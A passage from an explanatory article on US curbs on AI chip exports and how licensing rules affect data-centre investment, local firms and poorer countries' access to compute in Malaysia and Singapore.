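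Hiring inspectors would not cost much. Twenty of them at RM150,000 each would cost RM3 million a year, while Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data centre investment in nine months. The larger cost is lost business, which Malaysia would bear mainly to protect American security. Bankers told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, according to its article *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case US curbs could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to the newspaper's *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

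Critics also fear that strict foreign licensing will leave poorer countries without compute of their own. An economist says in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that the exemption for American-owned data centres could subject two companies in the same building to different rules. Singtel, a Singaporean company that rents chips mostly to domestic public bodies and researchers, needs a licence that an American competitor doesn't. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect Malaysia's data-centre industry to shift towards American companies too.

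Local companies could still rent compute from those American data centres, so the rules don't cut these countries off completely. But the companies would depend on a supplier that Washington can order to stop serving them, as foreign users of Fable 5 discovered in June 2026.

Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, thinks stricter oversight could help the country attract investors who want a secure location. That may work for Malaysia, which already has data centres and a functioning customs service. A country that needs ten years to build a licensing office can't wait that long to buy its first thousand chips. BIS could instead license a single operator there, on condition that the operator and the host government let outside inspectors visit at any time.
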